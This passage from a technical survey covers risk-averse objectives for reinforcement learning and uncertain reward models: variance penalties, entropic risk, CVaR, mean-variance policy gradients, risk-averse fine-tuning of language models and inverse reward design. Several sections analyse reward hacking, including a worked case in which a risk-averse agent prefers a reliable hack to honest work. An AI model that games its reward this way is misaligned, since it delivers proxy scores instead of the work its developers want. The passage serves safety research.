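| Entropic risk | reward | raises it a little | 0.54 | 1.48 |
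| CVaR | none | none outside the worst α | −1.00 | 1.30 |
| 25% quantile | none | none | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| Minimum | no coefficient | none | −1.00 | 1.30 |

The third column is an argument against the variance penalty for real costs, but the case is less clear for learned rewards, because an unusually high score may be an error that the policy has found. Suppose a response is worth 0, and four of five models score it correctly while the fifth mistakenly scores it h. The mean is h/5, which grows without limit as h increases. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty brings the result below zero once h exceeds 2.5. Entropic risk at β = 1 never exceeds about 0.22, and the minimum stays at 0. Penalizing unusually high scores therefore helps in this example, but it would do harm if the fifth model were the only one that was right.

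### An adversary who pays to change the odds

Entropic risk also has an interpretation that involves no exponentials. Imagine an adversary who replaces the estimated reward distribution p with another distribution Q in order to make the response look bad. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p, and the response's score is the adversary's best result:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}$$

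Let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r)e^(−r/β). Substituting it into the definition of the KL divergence shows that for every Q

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the divergence from Q* is never negative, so the adversary does best with Q = Q*, which leaves the entropic risk. For A at β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of a −1 from 20% to 93%. That lowers the expected reward from 2.2 to −0.73 but adds a divergence penalty of 1.27, for a sum of 0.54. At β = 0.25, the adversary puts practically all the probability on −1. The expected reward can't fall below −1 because none of the ten models gives a lower score, whereas the Gaussian approximation has no lower limit.

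Other limits on the adversary lead to other risk measures. To first order, lowering the expected reward by s standard deviations (sσ) requires a divergence of s²/2. If the adversary is penalized by β per unit of divergence, its net gain is sσ − βs²/2, which reaches its maximum of σ²/(2β) at s = σ/β, so the agent faces a variance penalty. If the divergence is instead capped at ρ, with no penalty below the cap, the adversary can lower the expected reward by √(2ρ)σ, which is a standard-deviation penalty.

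Neither result is specific to the KL divergence. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) states the variance version for any smooth divergence, and *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) proves the standard-deviation version for large samples. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds that the mean under the adversary's distribution falls by twice the net penalty, because the divergence term in the objective offsets half of the reduction.

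CVaR is the lowest expected score an adversary can produce by changing the outcomes' probabilities, when it can multiply each one by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5, the adversary can double the probability of a score of −1 to 40%, which gives A a CVaR of 1.4. With no limit, the adversary would put all the probability on the lowest score.

The interpretation does not specify what the adversary may change. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same identity to uncertainty about the mix of safety categories in the training data. If 60% of the examples are safe and 5% are severely unsafe, its adversary may change those shares but not the label of any example, so the method protects against a different mix but not against wrong labels. In Hahami and colleagues' formula, the adversary changes the distribution of one response's reward. If the ten scores in the example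 came from ten annotators, the arithmetic would be the same, but the adversary would exaggerate real disagreement instead of a possible error. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) makes a similar distinction for agents that learn a model of their environment. It applies entropic risk to uncertainty about the model because other risk-averse methods addressed only random outcomes.

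### The optimistic version

A Bayesian derivation that Hahami and colleagues also give leads to the opposite sign. It treats each response as either optimal or not, with a probability of being optimal proportional to e^(r/β). Taking the reference policy as the prior and conditioning on optimality by Bayes' rule gives a policy proportional to π_ref·e^(r/β), the same one that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. If r is uncertain, the probability of being optimal becomes the average of e^(r/β), and the effective reward is

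$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} + \cdots$$

Uncertainty now raises the score. At β = 1, A gets 2.78 and B gets 1.52. At β = 0.25, A gets 2.94, close to the highest score any model gave it, and the two models that gave it −1 hardly affect the result.

Hahami and colleagues regard the optimistic score as the right way to use an uncertain reward model under their assumption about optimality, as long as robustness is not a concern. They don't use it to address reward hacking, where they want a worst-case score, because it inflates the reward of uncertain responses. Training a policy on the optimistic score would favor responses on which the reward models disagree, and the high scores of those responses are the most likely to come from errors.

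The usual training objective is linear in r, so averaging it over an uncertain reward replaces r with its mean and adds neither a bonus nor a penalty for spread. The optimistic formula arises because the Bayesian derivation averages e^(r/β) instead, and the pessimistic formula arises because the other derivation assumes an adversary. A developer who trusts the estimated distribution and is neutral toward risk has no reason to use either formula.

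### Choosing λ

Developers usually have to tune λ. Hahami and colleagues propose a default that needs no tuning, which uses the coefficient of the KL penalty as the β in the entropic formula and sets λ = 1/(2β). The units are right because the KL divergence is a pure number, so its coefficient is in units of reward. If the developer doubles both the scores and β, the default λ halves and the ranking stays the same. The default also penalizes uncertainty more when β is small, which makes sense because a small β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, where the reward model is less reliable.

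Setting the two coefficients equal is still an assumption. One sets the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference policy, and the other sets the adversary's penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the estimate. Hahami and colleagues write that the two "need not coincide" and that they tie them together for simplicity. More generally, they allow a coefficient of cβ for the adversary, which makes λ equal to 1/(2cβ) and leaves c as a free parameter, just as λ was before.

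The default λ can also be very large. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization when they combined it with the variance penalty or the minimum. The default λ for that coefficient would be 50. B would then lose 2 points for a standard deviation of 0.2 and end up at −0.5, and A would score about −126. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5. That is a different procedure from PPO, so the result doesn't refute the default, but it shows that the default can be far from a value that worked.

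With a β that small, the spread of the scores is no longer small relative to β, so the formula holds only if the reward distribution is normal. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.01, the adversary moves the mean down by 100 standard deviations. No amount of preference data is enough to estimate the shape of the distribution that far out.

The exact formula would keep the result between the lowest score and the mean. But Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula reacts strongly to a single low score when β is small, and because κ₃ and κ₄ are hard to estimate from a few scores. The variance estimate is also imprecise. With five models and normally distributed scores, its relative standard error is about 71%, and λ multiplies that error as well.

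The default λ = 1/(2β) needs *calibrated* variances, meaning variances that match the size of the reward model's actual errors. Suppose the models agree too closely, so that the estimated variance is a quarter of the true error variance. The default penalty is then a quarter of what it should be. A developer who tunes λ against a good measure of quality can correct this by arriving at a value four times as large. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned values of λ have been compensating for errors like this. No single λ is right for all responses, though, if the variance is accurate for familiar ones and four times too small for unusual ones.

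Their derivation also takes μ and σ² from a posterior distribution. A plain average of several reward models includes no shrinkage, so the best λ for that average may also have to compensate for the missing shrinkage.

Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the calibration problem to the labels. Bradley-Terry training usually records only which response won, so a comparison that annotators found nearly even (51%) gets the same label as one they found obvious (99%). They suggest keeping the percentages and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. That should improve the predicted preference probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee the right variance for the underlying score, because a model can predict preferences accurately on average and still be overconfident about responses unlike those in its data.

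Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the coefficient from data instead. They solve the problem for many values of the coefficient, estimate the mean and variance of the reward on resampled data, and pick a point on the resulting curve. In an investment problem with 50 months of returns, every penalty lowered the expected utility, so a developer tuning for the mean alone would have chosen no penalty. But one setting reduced the variance by 42% while lowering expected utility by only 0.07%. Settings derived from the conventional confidence levels of 90% to 99% were much more conservative than necessary. In a second problem, predicting breast cancer diagnoses, a small penalty reduced the variance by 33% and improved the average by 1.1%.

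Applying this to a language model would require retraining reward models and policies on resampled comparisons, which takes far more compute than resampling 50 months of returns. The theory also assumes that rewards are concave in the decision and covers only small amounts of robustness, so it does not support a λ of 50.

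## Agents that avoid variable returns under a fixed reward function

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is older than learned reward models. It originally assumed that the reward function was correct and dealt only with the randomness of the policy and the environment, which Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) call inherent uncertainty in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*. It uses the same risk measures as before, but applies them to the returns of repeated episodes instead of the scores of several reward models. Since a return builds up over many steps, the agent also needs a way to plan for the risk measure step by step, which is straightforward for entropic risk but hard for variance.

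### Exponential utility

An agent that maximizes expected return can plan backward from the end of the episode. If J(s) is the highest expected return from state s onward, then

$$J(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + J(s')\big]$$

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and the backward calculation is *dynamic programming*. It works because the reward collected so far adds the same constant to every option, so the agent can ignore it.

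Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a risk-averse objective that keeps this property. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the formal description of a problem by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) Their agent maximizes the expected value of an exponential utility, −e^(−R/β), where R is the return. This gives the same ranking as entropic risk. The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product, so the agent can compute

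$$Z(s) = \min_a \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\, Z(s')\big]$$

where Z(s) is the lowest achievable average of e^(−R/β) from state s onward. Past rewards multiply every option by the same factor and therefore never change which option is best. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, list exponential utility among the few special cases in which a risk-averse agent needs no record of its past rewards. Tamar and colleagues preferred variance anyway, partly because they think people understand variance well but find it hard to choose the coefficient in an exponent.

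### The variance of a return

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derived a recursion for the variance of the return under a given policy. With discount factor γ, and with J(s) now the expected return under that policy, it has the form

$$V(s) = \mathrm{Var}\big[r + \gamma J(s')\big] + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The first term measures how much the next step can change the agent's expected return, and the second is the variance from later steps. The recursion evaluates a policy but does not find the best one. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's paper gave no optimization algorithm.

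A two-step example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis shows why the agent can't simply choose the best action at each step of such a recursion. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can take or decline a guaranteed reward of 1. If it always takes the reward, its return is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes the reward only after getting 0 first, its return is always 1.

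Under the mean-variance objective, the agent prefers the plan with the constant return whenever λ exceeds 2. It then turns down a certain reward of 1 at the second step if its earlier reward was high. An agent that started planning at the second step would take the reward at any λ, because it would be choosing between a certain 1 and a certain 0. Dynamic programming assumes that the later part of the best plan is also the best plan from that point on, which is not true here. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent with unexpectedly high early rewards may actively seek losses later to keep the variance small.

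The agent's decisions therefore have to depend on its accumulated reward as well as on the state. If the designers cap the variance instead of penalizing it, choosing at random can also help. Suppose one action's reward has mean and variance 0, another's has mean and variance 1, and the cap is 0.5. Always choosing the second action exceeds the cap, but choosing it a quarter of the time gives a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44. Randomizing doesn't help under a penalty, because the objective, E[R] − λE[R²] + λ(E[R])², is convex in the probability of following one plan rather than another, so a mixture of two plans never beats the better one.

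### How hard the optimization is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean return without exceeding a given variance, even if policies may use the whole history and choose actions at random. They assumed finite numbers of steps, states and actions, and known probabilities. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description.

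Their proof turns a list of numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, into a decision process. With probability 1/2 the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise the agent adds or subtracts each number in turn. The variance is zero only if this total is also 0, as with 3 + 5 − 8. Finding a policy with zero variance therefore means splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem.

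The penalized objective is also hard to maximize in the same construction. If the agent's total is w, the return has a mean of w/2 and a variance of w²/4, so the mean minus λ times the variance is highest when w = 1/λ. To reach that total, the agent again has to find the right combination of signs.

These proofs rely on large numbers. If all rewards are integers between −K and K and an episode has T steps, the accumulated reward R has at most 2KT + 1 possible values, which is 2,001 for K = 10 and T = 100. The agent can then treat the accumulated reward as part of the state. The averages of R and R² are both linear in the probabilities of R's possible values, so linear programming can find the lowest variance for a given mean in time polynomial in K. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give an approximation algorithm for rewards that aren't integers.

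Many practical policies depend only on the time and the current state. For policies of this kind, the problem is *strongly* NP-hard, so it remains hard even when all the numbers are small. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still reported that no existing approach could efficiently solve the problem with a fixed number of steps.

### A mean-variance policy gradient

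Tamar and colleagues gave up on finding the best policy overall and instead improved a given policy in small steps. Their method needs only sampled episodes. Let z be the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over all the steps of an episode, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Moving the parameters in the direction z makes the actions of that episode more probable. The standard policy gradient weights this direction by the return:

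$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R\,z]$$

The same identity holds for the squared return, so ∇E[R²] = E[R²z]. The variance is E[R²] − J², and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}[R^2 z] - 2J\,\nabla J$$

The agent then follows ∇J − λ∇V.

The term J∇J is hard to estimate because it is a product of two averages. One episode provides R as an estimate of J and Rz as an estimate of ∇J. Their product, R²z, averages to E[R²z] rather than J∇J because both estimates come from the same episode. For example, if the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the squared mean is 25, but the square of a single return is 0 or 100, which averages 50. The product of two independent returns averages 25, but it takes two episodes to compute.

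Tamar and colleagues avoid the second episode by keeping running averages of the return and its variance. The algorithm updates these averages faster than the policy, so they have time to settle before the policy changes much. They prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if the step sizes shrink suitably and some smoothness conditions hold. Their own version penalizes only the part of the variance above a cap.

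For a fixed λ, the formula simplifies. The average of z is zero, so subtracting the constant λJ² from every episode's weight doesn't change the gradient, which becomes

$$\nabla(J - \lambda V) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - \lambda (R-J)^2\big)\, z\Big]$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient with a modified return. At λ = 0.1, the modified return increases with R until R is 5 above the average, then decreases. An episode with a return 12 above the average counts for less than one at the average, because 12 − 0.1 × 144 = −2.4. The failure of monotonicity in the robot example therefore also affects learning.

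Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated investor who divides money between a safe asset that can be sold at any time and a riskier one that is locked in for several periods and may default. Maximizing the mean return produced a risky policy with higher gains than the policy with a variance cap. Maximizing the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation, produced a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset. They called for more research on this result and suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

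### The variance of per-step rewards

A bank may care about daily losses even if its position recovers by the end of the year. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, therefore penalize *reward volatility*, the variance of the reward at individual steps:

$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar J)^2\big]$$

Here J̄ is the average reward per step, and both averages give earlier steps more weight through the discount factor.

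The variance of the return includes the covariances between rewards at different steps, and reward volatility leaves them out. Each step then contributes its own penalty, and the future penalty follows a linear Bellman equation:

$$X(s,a) = (r - \bar J)^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[X(s',a')\big]$$

A standard policy gradient can use r − λ(r − J̄)² as its reward. Changing the policy also changes J̄, but this has no first-order effect on the penalty because deviations from J̄ average zero. An unbiased estimate of X requires three separate sets of episodes because J̄ appears twice in the square. Bisi and colleagues use one set and accept a small bias that disappears as the number of episodes grows.

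The variance of the return is provably at most ν²/(1−γ)², where ν² is the reward volatility. Reducing volatility therefore also limits the variance of the return, but the bound can be very loose. At γ = 0.99 it is 10,000ν², whereas independent rewards with variance ν² would give a return variance of only about 50ν².

An agent's return can have low variance even when its per-step rewards are volatile. Bisi and colleagues give the example of a stock that swings widely during the day but closes at its opening price. Volatility can be positive even when nothing is uncertain, as when an agent always receives 0 in one step and 10 in the next. In a one-step episode, volatility equals return variance. Penalizing volatility makes sense when the swings themselves are harmful.

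### Learning from the worst episodes

CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α, also has a policy gradient. The agent samples N episodes, finds the α-quantile q of their returns, and computes

$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le q} (R_i - q)\, z_i$$

Suppose N = 10, α = 0.3, and the three lowest returns are 2, 5 and 6. The quantile is 6, so these episodes have weights of −4, −1 and 0, and the policy moves away from the actions in the two worst ones. The other seven episodes have no influence, even if one of them contains a far better strategy. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) calls this problem "blindness to success", citing Greenberg and colleagues (2022) for the name. If all the episodes in the worst fraction have the same return, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change.

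A small α makes the waste worse. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), which derived a sampling-based gradient of this kind, recommends importance sampling in that case, drawing bad episodes more often and correcting their weights. Greenberg and colleagues use a similar approach that requires some control over the environment's randomness. Mead and colleagues (2025) instead replace each return R with the smaller of R and the quantile of the best policy. Every episode then contributes, but all returns above the quantile count the same.

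CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, so Luo and Delage can optimize a weighted sum of CVaR and this average without changing the objective. The quantiles let them use a form of dynamic programming that learns from every episode, including the successful ones. In their experiments, this method needed substantially less data than the plain CVaR gradient.

### Risk-averse language models

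*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies the CVaR approach to RLHF with a fixed reward model. In each iteration, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and PPO updates it using only the lowest-scoring responses. To limit blindness to success, training starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and uses the whole batch at first. The share of responses it keeps then shrinks steadily to α.

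In the first task, the model completed movie reviews from the IMDB website, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. In the other two, it continued comments from the Jigsaw and RealToxicityPrompts datasets, and a second classifier scored how free of toxicity they were. The results below are average scores on the worst prompts, with higher scores being better:

| Task | Policy | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
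|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| IMDB | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 results are averages over three training runs. The gains on the toxicity tasks were several times the standard deviations across runs, which were below 0.08. The IMDB result is less certain because its standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J comparison used only one run, which reached its time limit after 70% of the training data.

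Chaudhary and colleagues select the lowest scores from the whole batch, and these tend to come from hostile prompts. The method therefore trains the policy more on hard prompts, which is different from training it to avoid variable responses to any one prompt. They report that the risk-averse policy did better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts, not only the worst ones. If training had reached the optimum, the policy trained to maximize the mean should have had the higher mean, so part of the gain probably comes from better training rather than risk aversion.

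The scores also don't show whether the text improved. One IMDB prompt calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model's continuation, "was fantastic and I loved", scored 0.69, while the ordinary model's scored −1.50. Chaudhary and colleagues cite perplexity, which rose only from 44.3 to 47.4 with GPT-2, as evidence that their model's text is coherent. But they measured how well each model predicts a fixed set of positive texts, and a model can do well on that test while contradicting its prompts.

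Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one policy whose user can choose α when running it. They take the worst fraction separately for each prompt. A small network predicts a threshold η for each combination of prompt and α, and training maximizes

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\,0)\big], \qquad G = r - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

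where G is the reward after the KL penalty. The best threshold is the α-quantile of G, at which the expression equals CVaR. To make the policy depend on α, they add five sets of adjustments to some of its attention parameters, and another small network chooses how to mix them. In the main experiments with Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, this added only about 1% more parameters.

If the policy can represent any distribution over responses, the optimal policy is the same for every α. The best policy under ordinary RLHF is π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under this policy, G equals β log Z for every response, so the average G of its worst responses, which is its CVaR, equals its overall average. No policy can have a higher average G, and CVaR never exceeds the average, so the ordinary RLHF policy maximizes CVaR at every α. Any differences between settings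 of α must come from the limits of the network or from training that stops short of the optimum.

Both limits apply in practice, and the measured differences were large. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained on α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested on the values in between. On Safe-RLHF, a benchmark for harmful answers, they measured the average score of the worst fraction α, with higher scores meaning less harm:

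| Model | Tested at α = 0.2 | Tested at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed, trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One policy with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable policy nearly matched models trained for each test. But the model trained at α = 0.1 also came close in both columns, and it beat the model trained at 0.9 even when tested at 0.8. On this benchmark, always using the most cautious setting would have reduced performance only slightly. On IMDB, the adjustable policy did better than the most cautious model at α = 0.8 (0.90 versus 0.79), but the standard deviations across five runs were 0.20 and 0.25.

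The reward and cost models that produced these scores are proxies, and Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing against them may cause reward hacking. As a partial check, they had another language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the answers. On Safe-RLHF, it chose answers from the models trained for each α over those from the adjustable policy in 52.5 to 56.4% of comparisons. By this measure, the adjustable policy is about as good as separate risk-averse models. The comparison didn't include ordinary RLHF, so it doesn't show whether risk aversion reduces hacking.

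### A hack with no variance

All of these methods treat the given reward as correct. If it is only a proxy, an agent that avoids variable returns may prefer a reward hack to honest work. Suppose a hack earns a proxy reward of 10 every time, while honest work earns 13 with probability 0.75 and 4 otherwise. Honest work has a mean of 10.75 and a variance of about 15.2, so a risk-neutral agent works honestly. With λ = 0.1, honest work is worth only 9.23, and the agent takes the hack. The other risk measures can lead to the same choice:

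| Objective | Hack | Honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.75 |
| Mean minus 0.1 times the variance | 10 | 9.23 |
| Entropic risk, β = 5 | 10 | 8.92 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 10 | 8.50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 10 | 4.00 |

The hack is more attractive at any λ above about 0.05 or any α below 0.75. Training with the mean-variance policy gradient also makes the hack more probable if the agent starts out working honestly. J is then 10.75, and the hack's modified return is 10 − 0.1 × 0.75², or 9.94, while the modified return for honest work averages 9.23. The plain CVaR gradient at α = 0.2 would not change an honest agent's policy, but only because the worst fifth of its returns are all 4, which makes the gradient zero.

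Some hacks are unreliable. Suppose a different hack yields a reward of 15, but an audit detects it one time in four and sets the reward to 0. Its mean reward is 11.25, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it to honest work. Its variance is about 42, which lowers its value to 7.03 at λ = 0.1, so the risk-averse agent works honestly. Risk aversion therefore helps against hacks whose proxy reward varies more than that of honest work, but does harm when the reward for honest work varies more.

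Reward models may well allow reliable hacks. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, padding an answer dependably raises its score, whereas the agent may or may not find a correct solution to a hard problem. More episodes would only confirm that the hack always earns 10. To recognize that 10 might be the wrong reward, the agent would have to be uncertain about the reward function itself.

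## Agents that plan with a distribution over reward functions

An agent can represent its uncertainty about the reward function as a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. A plan has a different expected return under each candidate, and the spread of these returns reflects epistemic uncertainty rather than randomness within an episode. The agent looks for a plan that does acceptably under most candidates. It needs evidence about which candidates are plausible, and one source is the reward function that the designers wrote.

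### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favors short routes and penalizes grass, and she tests it only on those terrains. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in Alice's tests, so the missing penalty is no evidence that lava is harmless.

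The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy reward if it leads to behavior in the training environment that scores well under the true reward. Rewards are linear, so a trajectory earns wᵀφ, where φ lists its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and w holds the weights. If Alice writes the weights w̃, and the robot's training behavior then has average features φ̃, the probability of her choice is

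$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here w is the true reward, β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written. Multiplying by a prior over w gives the posterior.

No trajectory in the training environment touches lava, whichever proxy Alice writes, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior, while the posterior for the grass weight moves toward a penalty.

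Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first sums over only a random sample of proxies. The second finds how the robot behaves in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behavior as if she had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior.

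A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. Suppose that crossing one lava cell saves 0.5 compared with a detour, and that lava's weight is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The expected weight is 0, so an agent that maximizes expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. Crossing then scores −0.5 relative to the detour. A mean-variance agent would also take the detour if λ exceeded 0.5, because the variance is 1.

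### The Lavaland test

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the cells in the test maps. The researchers measured how often a robot using their method entered a lava cell, and compared it with a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognize lava, but the proxy's weight for it was arbitrary. Another version modeled reward hacking with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. Training behavior depends only on the sum of the two sensors' weights, so a reward of 1 for the target could come entirely from either sensor's weight or be split between the two. Under the worst of these possibilities, a cell is worth entering only if both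 sensors identify it as the target.

In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava. Each cell produced 50 noisy measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. The proxy was either a linear regression on the measurements or a set of weights on the output of a classifier that had to label each cell as target, dirt or grass.

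The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both simple versions, and the regression version gave a similar result. Both robots did worse with the classifier, partly because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the rates only in a bar chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with later work. The proxies came from formulas and random draws, not from people trying to write a good reward function.

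A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain also avoids valuable terrain, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer about such cases. The method also needs a prior that includes a good approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the general requirements as a prior over true rewards and a workable way to approximate the posterior. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear function of those values would describe what Alice wants, so inference could not find one. Systematic mistakes by the designer would also violate the error model, which treats mistakes as independent.

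### Why the worst case needs a baseline

Adding a constant to every plan's reward doesn't change which plan is best, just as a constant offset doesn't matter in a Bradley-Terry model. But it does matter once the agent compares several reward functions. Suppose an agent considers two equally likely ones:

| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
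| Plan B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Plan A, after subtracting 10 from function 2 | 3 | −8 | −8 |
| Plan B, after subtracting 10 from function 2 | 1 | −7 | −7 |

Function 2 scores B one point higher than A both before and after the subtraction, so it represents the same preferences. The worst-case planner nevertheless switches from A to B, because function 2 now gives the lower score for both plans. The subtraction also affects a planner that penalizes variance. It raises A's variance from 0.25 to 30.25 and B's from 1 to 16, so A goes from being the less variable plan to the more variable one. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking by mean score, since A leads by 0.5 either way.

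The remedy is to measure reward relative to a baseline under each function. If standing still earns 1 under function 1 and 0 under function 2, then A is worth 2 more than standing still under both functions, and B is worth 0 more under function 1 and 3 more under function 2. The agent therefore chooses A, and a constant added to either function cancels out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines: the starting state, the average features of the training behavior, and a term that compares a trajectory with all the others available. The training behavior worked best, which they attribute to the training and test maps being similar. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), also lists comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious plan.

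A baseline removes the arbitrary constant, but it also becomes the agent's default. If plan B is the baseline, B scores 0 and A's worst case is −1, so the agent chooses B. If A is the baseline, the agent chooses A. Under worst-case planning, the agent departs from the baseline only if another plan is better under every sampled reward function. Designers therefore need a baseline that is safe to fall back on, which rules out standing still for a car on a highway, for example.

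Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that taking the worst case at each step was more robust than taking it once for the whole trajectory. They suspect this is because they used a limited number of samples. When the worst case is taken over a whole trajectory, a single sampled reward function has to assign a low value to every dangerous terrain at once.

### Weighing the average against the worst candidates

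Pure worst-case planning lets one implausible candidate decide everything. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise called BROIL. Their agent learns from demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks the better action, and it samples reward functions from the resulting posterior. It then solves

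$$\max_\pi\;\; w\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]$$

where ρ(π,R) is the expected return of policy π under reward function R. At w = 1 the agent maximizes the average over the posterior, and at w = 0 it considers only the worst fraction α of reward functions. (Brown and colleagues call the weight λ and write the worst 5% as α = 0.95. Here w avoids confusion with the variance coefficient, and α is the fraction itself.)

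Because ρ averages over many episodes, the objective does not depend on luck within an episode. The averaging also makes the objective much easier to optimize than the variance of returns under one reward function, which is NP-hard to optimize. Let u(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The expected return under R is the sum of u(s,a)R(s,a), which is linear in u. The threshold formula from risk-conditioned fine-tuning also gives the CVaR of these sums, so the whole problem becomes a linear program.

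A mean-variance version is tractable for the same reason. If the posterior over rewards has mean r̄ and covariance Σ, the objective is

$$u^\top \bar r - \lambda\, u^\top \Sigma\, u$$

This is a concave quadratic function of u, and standard solvers find its maximum efficiently.

Brown and colleagues solved the linear program for a grid with 3,600 states in about 119 seconds on a laptop. They contrast this with an earlier method, which took two hours to optimize the CVaR of random returns on a grid of similar size. The 119 seconds don't include inferring the posterior, which requires solving a planning problem for each sampled reward function.

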